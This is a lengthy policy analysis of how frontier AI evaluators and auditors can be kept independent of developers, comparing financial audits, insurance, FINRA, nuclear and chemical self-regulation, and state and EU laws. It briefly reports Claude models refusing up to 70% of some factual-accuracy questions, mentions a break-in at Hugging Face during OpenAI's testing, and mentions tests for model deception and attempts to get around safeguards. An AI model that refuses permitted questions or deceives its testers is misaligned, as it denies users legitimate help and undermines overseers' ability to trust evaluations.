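Scientific journals already have a simple solution. *PNAS*, a leading journal, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar question in AEF-1 would also have covered a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI. That report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

On control, Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, a company that OpenAI named in November as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a competitor would gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Medical guideline panels in the United States treat a tie to a competing drug maker as a relevant conflict for the same reason.

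Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is the hardest pressure for a standard to address. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation. An evaluator can hardly disclose that hope the way it can disclose who pays it. Only the developer, or a law that guarantees access, can remove the pressure.

The AI Evaluator Forum had already asked for more than AEF-1 in September. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for developers to use several evaluators and give them full editorial control. Under the letter's conditions, developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. METR's November assessment did not meet the condition on editorial control, because Anthropic decided what to redact.

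Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition about other business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed the consulting firm as an evaluator, along with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially, and Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on one partner. But Accenture has a reason to want Claude to look safe, because it sells Claude to its clients.

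### Donors, former colleagues and political attacks

Bak-Coleman had already criticized the whole field in November. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Many members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Its donors often regard AI as a threat to humanity, and some of them had also invested in AI companies. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asked whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with this structure.

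People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which led to his December post. Curi reported another defence from AI companies and safety officials, that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluate what the models can do. This is true, but it explains why the conflicts exist and doesn't reduce them. A rule that excluded everyone with a recent tie might leave only evaluators who don't understand the models. Disclosing ties and keeping conflicted staff off particular assessments would lose much less expertise.

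Bak-Coleman's point about conflicts of interest does not depend on finding a distorted report. Showing that nobody at METR receives a fee would not answer it either, because loyalty alone seems to have biased the agents who were paid a flat fee in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. In September, critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a fair answer to criticism of that investigation, but it would not justify having the same investigator lead another one at OpenAI.

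Critics suspect that donors bias evaluators in two partly conflicting ways. A donor who owns AI shares would prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone may prefer an alarming one. METR's reviews of Anthropic do not fit either pattern neatly, because METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about the warning threshold. A government that distrusts these groups could fund its own testers or hire contractors. Contractors have weaknesses too, because many existing evaluations grew out of marketing. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that these evaluations often leave out how frequently a model creates security flaws.

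### Safeguards for a profession of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose to make AI auditing more like financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for the most agreeable auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

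Cooling-off periods reduce the value of a job offer, one of the parts of *g* that remain when the developer pays no fee. US law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Several generations of AI models can appear in a year, so an auditor's inside knowledge would be stale by the end of it. That protects the audit from favours, but it also makes auditing less attractive to the best researchers.

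Financial auditors still depend on fees from their clients, sometimes with disastrous consequences. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting there. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Congress responded by restricting the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the inequality, inspections raise *d* and the threat of losing accreditation raises *L*.

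They would also have an audit's findings lapse if the company changes the model or its safeguards in a way that undermines those findings. This matters much more for AI than for factory chimneys, because a developer can change a model within days.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could gain business from more compulsory auditing, including METR, Transluce and an insurance start-up called the AI Underwriting Company. They also know the work better than almost anyone. It is somewhat reassuring that they ask for an inspector to oversee them.

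Some outside testing can be done without the developer's cooperation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned in the month he vetoed SB 1047, recommends legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators. These would protect researchers who test released models in good faith from being sued or cut off for breaking the terms of service. Such researchers don't need an invitation from the developer, so they don't have to worry about losing one. But safe harbours only help with testing products that the public can already use.

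### Licensed private verifiers

Several lawmakers want to turn auditing into a form of regulation. Under their proposals, the state sets safety goals and licenses an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that certifies developers against those goals. Several IVOs would compete. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, which she calls regulatory markets, and a nonprofit called Fathom has written model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main versions:

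- The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. These would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from liability lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. It failed in the 2026 session.
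- Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 that creates a pilot lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster than a legislature. They are probably right about speed. The weakness of these proposals is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifier, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Competition could make this worse, because a verifier with a reputation for strictness would lose clients to a lenient one. A state can withdraw a verifier's licence, but it first has to discover that the verifier was lenient, and lenient and strict verifiers look much the same after a year without incidents.

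Rewarding certification with protection from lawsuits can weaken a company's incentive to test. In the earlier release example, the company bears $50 million of the expected harm that testing would prevent. If a certificate's legal protection removed four-fifths of that, the company's share would fall to $10 million, and it would have even less reason to test. The public would gain only if the verifier insisted on the testing that liability no longer encouraged. A lenient verifier under SB 813 could therefore have left people worse off than no verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

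Connecticut's version is safer in this respect because a court can still examine whether the certificate was justified. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to hire a verifier and undergo an audit even if it saw no advantage in one. Reporting to federal overseers would also give the government information that it now gets mostly through voluntary arrangements. None of these measures by itself gives an IVO the power to halt a release.

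### Separating the auditor from the developer's money

Lawmakers could keep licensed verifiers but change who hires them. A public body could assign an IVO to each developer at random and pay it from a levy on all of them. That would copy the two features of the Gujarat trial that the current proposals lack. If auditing each of six developers cost $20 million a year, an invented but generous figure, the total would be $120 million a year, which is less than one developer in the example gains by releasing a single model early.

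An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. Evaluators would no longer depend on a single company, but they would still depend on the industry, because developers run the Forum and could reduce the fund if evaluators became too troublesome. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, which would put more distance between evaluators and developers.

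Random assignment has been hard to enact. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new complex security, instead of letting issuers choose. The final law of 2010 only required a study and left the decision to the securities regulator, which never set up the board. Critics of the plan worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have little reason to improve. The same objection applies to AI. Gujarat addressed it by basing part of auditors' pay on accuracy, and an AI regulator could also reward accuracy by giving fewer assignments to evaluators whose findings fail a recheck.

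### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers favors having models checked by someone who loses money when the check is wrong. If the law required every frontier developer to carry liability insurance, insurers would have to pay for accidents, so they would want to know how dangerous each model was. They could send in their own evaluators and charge more for risky releases. Insurers have done this since the nineteenth century. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because preventing explosions reduced the claims it had to pay.

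In the release example, testing lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so an insurer covering $20 billion of the harm would save $200 million in expected claims if the company tested. If the insurer passed on the whole saving as a lower premium, the company would save as much by testing as the $200 million it gains by rushing. With any cover above $20 billion, the company would wait. No regulator would have to decide whether the model was ready, and the arrangement would work even if the company were worth far less than the damage it might do.

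The example assumes that the insurer knows how much the testing reduces the risk. If the insurer thought the tests reduced it by only half a percentage point, the discount would be $100 million and the company would release the model anyway. Insurers therefore need evaluators as much as regulators do. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a market for frontier AI insurance has been slow to develop because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Insurance would give evaluators a better source of income, but it could not replace them.

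Rare catastrophes are also hard to price. Car insurers learn from millions of crashes, whereas no AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after *n* years without an accident, they can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 3/*n*. To show that a developer's yearly chance of catastrophe was below one in a thousand, an insurer would need 3,000 accident-free years. Six developers would take 500 years to accumulate that record, and their models would be very different after the first two or three.

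An insurer could instead rely on expert judgement, as insurers do for satellites and new kinds of building. But experts' judgements about AI vary enormously. For $20 billion of cover, a one in 10,000 chance each year of a claim for the full amount implies a fair premium of $2 million, and a one in 100 chance implies $200 million. An insurer that charges too little may collect premiums for years before anyone finds out, and it will win customers from more careful competitors in that time.

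The insurance group AIG did something very similar before 2008. It had its own capital at risk but still charged little for protection against defaults on mortgage securities, because it thought losses were almost impossible. It ended up needing a government rescue of up to $182 billion. Like a developer, an insurer can't lose more than it is worth, so it also has a reason to discount the worst outcomes. A regulator would have to make AI insurers hold large reserves, and many might decline to offer cover. Some have already asked for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly.

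American nuclear plant owners share liability for accidents too large for a single insurer to cover. Each reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, where the law caps their liability. A similar pool for AI would be better than relying on a developer that can pay almost nothing. But against a $100 billion accident, $16 billion of cover would justify a discount of at most $160 million for the extra testing. The company in the example would still do better by rushing, and if the accident happened, the public would bear the remaining $84 billion of damage.

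## Industry bodies and review by rival companies

American nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents and inspect each other's plants. In July 2026 Musk suggested something similar for AI. Nine days earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded standards body. Both men wanted experts to do the checking, and most experts on frontier models work for companies that build them.

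### Musk's plan for peer review

Musk set out his plan in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, published on 23 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported three parts:

1. The leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems.
2. A company gives its competitors a week or two of early access to a new model, so that they can review it before release.
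3. The government acts only if a company is not working on a security problem that someone has flagged.

Musk wanted reviews by rival companies to start "immediately". He preferred competitors to officials because he thought someone in government without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was ready. He was even willing to talk to Altman, whom he had fought in court that spring.

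The plan sets no standard that a model must meet and gives reviewers no power to delay a release. If a competitor found a serious flaw, the developer could say it was working on the problem and still release the model on schedule. The review period is also short. METR spent 10 business days reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on Anthropic's own figures. Reviewing models just before release would also not have prevented OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. OpenAI disclosed the break-in just after Musk recorded the interview.

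### What competitors would do with early access

A competitor's engineers know where models tend to fail because their own have failed in the same places, and they have a motive to look hard for flaws. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The models were already on sale, so even harsh findings could not have delayed their launch.

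Companies also worry about copying. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude and accused OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A rival reviewing a model could train its own model on the answers, or time a product launch to spoil the developer's. The developer could limit the damage by logging every query. Anyone can query a model once it is on sale, so early access mostly gives a copier a head start of a week or two.

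A reviewer who gains from a delay may also find faults that are not there. This happened in the American boiler industry in 1971. A small company called Hydrolevel had begun to win customers from McDonnell & Miller, the dominant maker of a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president sat on the committee that interpreted the engineering society's safety code. He helped to draft a question to the committee and then the committee's answer, which implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The sales staff showed the answer to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. The US Supreme Court held the engineering society liable in 1982. (The committee's chairman, who took part, worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, the insurer with the long record of careful inspections.)

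AI companies that review each other repeatedly have the opposite temptation, to go easy on a rival now in return for an easy review later. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each loses $50 million on average if both rush and nothing if both test, so both would benefit from honest reviews that made them test. But if the delay for testing also cost each company $80 million in permanently lost sales, each would be $30 million better off if they approved each other's untested models, while outsiders would still bear an expected loss of $1.9 billion.

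Peer review can therefore stop one company from getting ahead by cutting corners, but it gives neither company a reason to consider the harm to everyone else. Gan's model suggests that stopping the race would still be worth a lot, but reviewers would need the power to hold back an AI system to do that.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning competitors about a security flaw is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing with them to postpone several releases might, because it limits what customers can buy. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

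Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already chosen competition. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to join Musk's calls with rivals but decide alone how to respond to anything it heard.

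### How other companies responded, and the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies rejected Musk's idea, according to *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026), a German report from September. They had reason to, both because of the risk of copying and because Musk had spent the spring suing one of the companies whose unreleased models he wanted to see.

Most of them already had a more limited arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to advance safety research, develop tests and share good practice, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* adds that the founders promised more than $10 million for outside research, which would cover about half of one audit at the generous price assumed earlier.

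Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Forum members do not share unreleased models, and the Forum cannot make a member do anything. Musk could have tried the first part of his plan, the regular calls, by applying for xAI to join the Forum.

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July after briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials. In Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the new body would work as follows:

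- **Money.** Most of it would come from the industry, and there would have to be enough to hire first-rate researchers and buy computing power for large-scale tests.
- **Board.** Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would have seats. Hassabis told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members should hold a majority.
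- **Scope.** The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Other models would be exempt.
- **Testing.** Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and other dangerous capabilities, as well as deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
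- **Compulsion.** Submitting a model would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

Developers would help write the first tests. This is a weakness because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it safer. Hassabis wants the body to build enough expertise to write its own secret tests later. He also wants it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger becomes serious enough. Musk described a similar power to the governors in 2017.

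The plan was popular at first. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions", but about six weeks later, if *The Wall Street Journal*'s report is correct, he urged Trump to reject it.

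Part of this support came from the plan's vagueness about timing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety laboratory, told Kahn's readers that the plan lacked a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory tests. Hassabis wrote only that compulsion "could quickly follow". A company that disliked compulsory tests could therefore support the plan and later argue that the tests were not yet reliable enough.

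### How FINRA works

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes binding rules for its members under government supervision. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains what makes the rules binding.

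Any firm that wants to trade securities for the public has to join FINRA. More than 3,000 have done so, and their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

FINRA writes the rules, and the SEC must approve any major one after inviting public comment, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA's inspectors examine firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion ends the firm's business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm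 before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power without supervision.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 | Musk's peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must companies take part?** | Yes, by law | Not at first | No | No |
| **Who approves the rules?** | The SEC | A federal agency would oversee the body | No government body | There are no rules |
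| **What happens to a company that breaks them?** | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, it could not sell the model in the US | Not yet decided | The government may step in |
| **Who pays?** | Members, through compulsory fees | Mostly the industry | The industry, presumably | Each reviewer |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks, Washington seemed likely to create a body similar to FINRA. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI standards body under the SEC. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan would have needed an executive order and that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration.

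The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a body of their own since before Amodei called for coordinated testing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. By 24 September, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies had decided to start without government oversight and were aiming to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but do not appear to have launched it by early December.

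The most detailed account of the authority's tasks is a Chinese-language article, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The authority would turn the laboratories' voluntary promises into practical standards, set rules for reporting incidents, support outside tests before release and decide who is qualified to audit a model or a laboratory. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as the Commerce Department's AI centre does now. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He is a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June.

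These tasks are useful, particularly the last one. The six companies in the White House accord must hire auditors by the end of December, and nobody has yet defined what an AI auditor should know. But the authority would have no supervisor, no power to make anyone join and, so far, no penalties. It is closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA, though it would have more tasks than the Forum.

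Smaller competitors have another complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere also had the lowest score of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, so it might find strict standards expensive. Gomez's concern could be valid even if Cohere also wants to avoid that expense, and a board with seats for small developers and outsiders would address the concern either way. Under a government supervisor, Cohere could also object to a rule before it took effect.

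### Whether FINRA is a good model

Critics accuse FINRA of protecting the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has done so repeatedly, Kahn reports, and whistleblowers have said that it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in disputes with brokers, searched public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

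Brokers who misbehave often stay in the industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records that advisers have to file with regulators. Seven per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct again. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them. However, the records include some fairly minor disputes, and the economists could do the study partly because FINRA makes brokers' histories public.

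Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. FINRA's largest penalty as of 2021 was about $70 million, against the trading app Robinhood. It included $57 million in fines, which was less than two weeks of Robinhood's revenue that year. In the example of the two racing AI companies, only an expected fine above $150 million would make testing the better choice, so an AI industry body that set fines as FINRA does would not change their behaviour by fines alone, although suspending a model could cost a developer far more.

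Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, defends FINRA by comparing it with the alternatives. The SEC has reviewed the arrangement several times over the decades and each time concluded that the industry's expertise, speed and money outweighed the danger of capture. Scandals also led to repairs. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The brokers' own association was responsible for policing them, and the SEC afterwards made it put more outsiders on its board. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after Bernard Madoff's fraud. (The SEC had missed that fraud as well, despite several warnings, so government supervision is no guarantee.)

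An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members instead of FINRA's 3,000. Thomas thinks this would make each one easier to watch, but it would also make each one harder to punish. FINRA's average member contributes about $430,000 a year, so FINRA could expel it with little effect on its budget. If six AI companies shared the cost of a standards body equally, expelling one would cost the body a sixth of its income. If membership were voluntary, a company could also threaten to leave, which stockbrokers cannot do. Compulsory fees would remove that threat, and they are a major difference between FINRA and an auditor that one company hires.

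### The chemical industry's experiment

The chemical industry has tried a standards body without a government supervisor. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which from 1989 required members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealing with neighbours. Members reported on their own progress, and no outsider checked the reports. The association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

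Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law requires large plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release, so King and Lenox could follow about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, including many that never joined the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

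The study found that dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. Pollution fell across the industry during those years, but members improved more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. A likely reason is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it followed the codes, and companies with poor reputations had the most to gain.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't show. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger handled this problem more carefully and reached a harsher result, finding that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But the same two economists also found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds.

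One would expect this contrast if companies follow voluntary rules when ignoring them would harm the companies themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from legal pollution falls on neighbours. By this reasoning, a voluntary AI authority would probably be good at helping laboratories prevent the theft of their weights, but would do much less about dangers that fall mainly on strangers. The chemical association eventually decided it needed stronger checks, and in the 2000s it made members hire outside auditors to certify that they followed the programme.

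### Why nuclear operators police each other successfully

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better example for defenders of self-regulation. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Teams that include engineers from other utilities spend about two weeks at each plant, roughly every two years, and INPO then grades the plant. In its early years, INPO told the utilities' chief executives one another's grades at a closed meeting, so those with badly run plants had to face peers who knew about it.

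Reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to INPO alone. Both also missed problems, including corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

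The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and his account suggests that it depended on several conditions:

- Every operator believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry.
- Most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant.
- The utilities' shared insurer required them to belong to INPO and took its grades into account when setting premiums.
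- The NRC could close a plant, which gave managers a reason to listen to INPO first.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the last condition mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

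INPO is the closest precedent for Musk's plan, since people from the same industry do the reviewing, but AI developers meet few of these conditions. They compete fiercely for the same customers, there is hardly any insurance for catastrophic AI accidents, and no US agency can close a laboratory that ignores its reviewers. They do share a fate to some extent, because one company's disaster could lead to severe laws for all of them, but even that is uncertain. Trump called the warnings about AI "hoaxes" in September, so a company might expect the federal government to tolerate a lot before acting. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, which makes operators more candid but leaves the public relying on the NRC to notice if INPO becomes too lenient.

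### The case for a supervised body, and the objections

Thomas wants Congress to create a new agency and make every developer above certain thresholds join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) under it. The Frontier Model Forum could become that SRO. If a new model scored above the limit on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were poor, the SRO could block the release, and if the company released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend it and impose fines. The agency could go to court if the SRO did nothing.

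Members could then coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, because Congress would have authorised it. No company would lose customers by testing, since its competitors would have to test too. The SRO could also update a benchmark immediately, subject to the agency's veto, instead of waiting for Congress. Thomas admits that the industry might capture the SRO but points out that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which is harder to see than a vote on a public board.

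The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also treats a body that reports to the SEC as reasonable, but with more conditions. Its three contributors, two of whom were senior government AI officials, fear that laboratories would grant or refuse access as they liked. They also expect foreign spies to target a body that holds every laboratory's unreleased models, a danger FINRA has never faced. They would divide the work into three parts: shared testing equipment, which companies could pay for; deciding what counts as safe, which no company money would fund; and evaluations, which a separate group would carry out.

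Thomas, by contrast, would give every member company a seat on the board and fund the body entirely through fees. The Council's version seems safer. The safety threshold determines how much a company has to spend and how long it has to wait, so companies have the most to gain from influencing it. Researchers on loan from the laboratories could still give advice. Funding independent of the companies would have to come from taxpayers or donors, though, and donors to AI safety have critics too.

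Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, objects to making a self-regulatory organization (SRO) the main regulator. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he accepts that an SRO could play a narrow part, but warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, likewise argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for going beyond self-regulation so that laboratories' decisions serve the public interest.

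These objections are much stronger against the planned Standards Authority than against Thomas's proposal. An agency would have final authority over his SRO's rules and penalties, which is much of what Steele and Wheeler want. They still disagree with Thomas about the agency's daily work. In his version it mostly reviews the SRO's work, and an agency that rarely examines a model itself could become unable to judge whether the SRO is doing its job well. The FAA had this problem with Boeing. The agency would need some testers of its own, even if they duplicated part of the SRO's work.

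Some people distrust a government regulator more than they distrust the industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House's control. Wanting independence from the president is reasonable, and a standards body could have it while still being subject to law. Congress could give the body legal powers and protect its board from dismissal over a single unwelcome decision.

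Supporters of the Standards Authority can reply that a voluntary body is better than nothing while Congress fails to act, and that lawmakers could adopt its standards later, as California did with companies' safety frameworks. But companies can also cite a voluntary body as a reason to delay a law. The Authority's founders could guard against this by committing now to a date on which they will ask Congress for a supervisor and compulsory membership and, until then, by publishing which companies have failed a test.

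## Laws and agencies that can compel a developer

OpenAI could leave the planned Standards Authority at any time. Only a government can hold a company to rules it has not accepted, and a few governments now do this with frontier AI developers. California, New York and the European Union have laws for the companies that build the most capable models, and Illinois has joined them, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US Congress has passed no similar law, but the federal government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

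### What the three laws require

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers risk locking in useless rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence about risks that later laws can use.

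The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

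The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to comply** | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same two tests, from 1 January 2027 | Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
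| **What they publish** | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
| **What they report to officials** | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and risks from models used internally | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents "without undue delay", and technical documents on request |
| **Who enforces** | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission |
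| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
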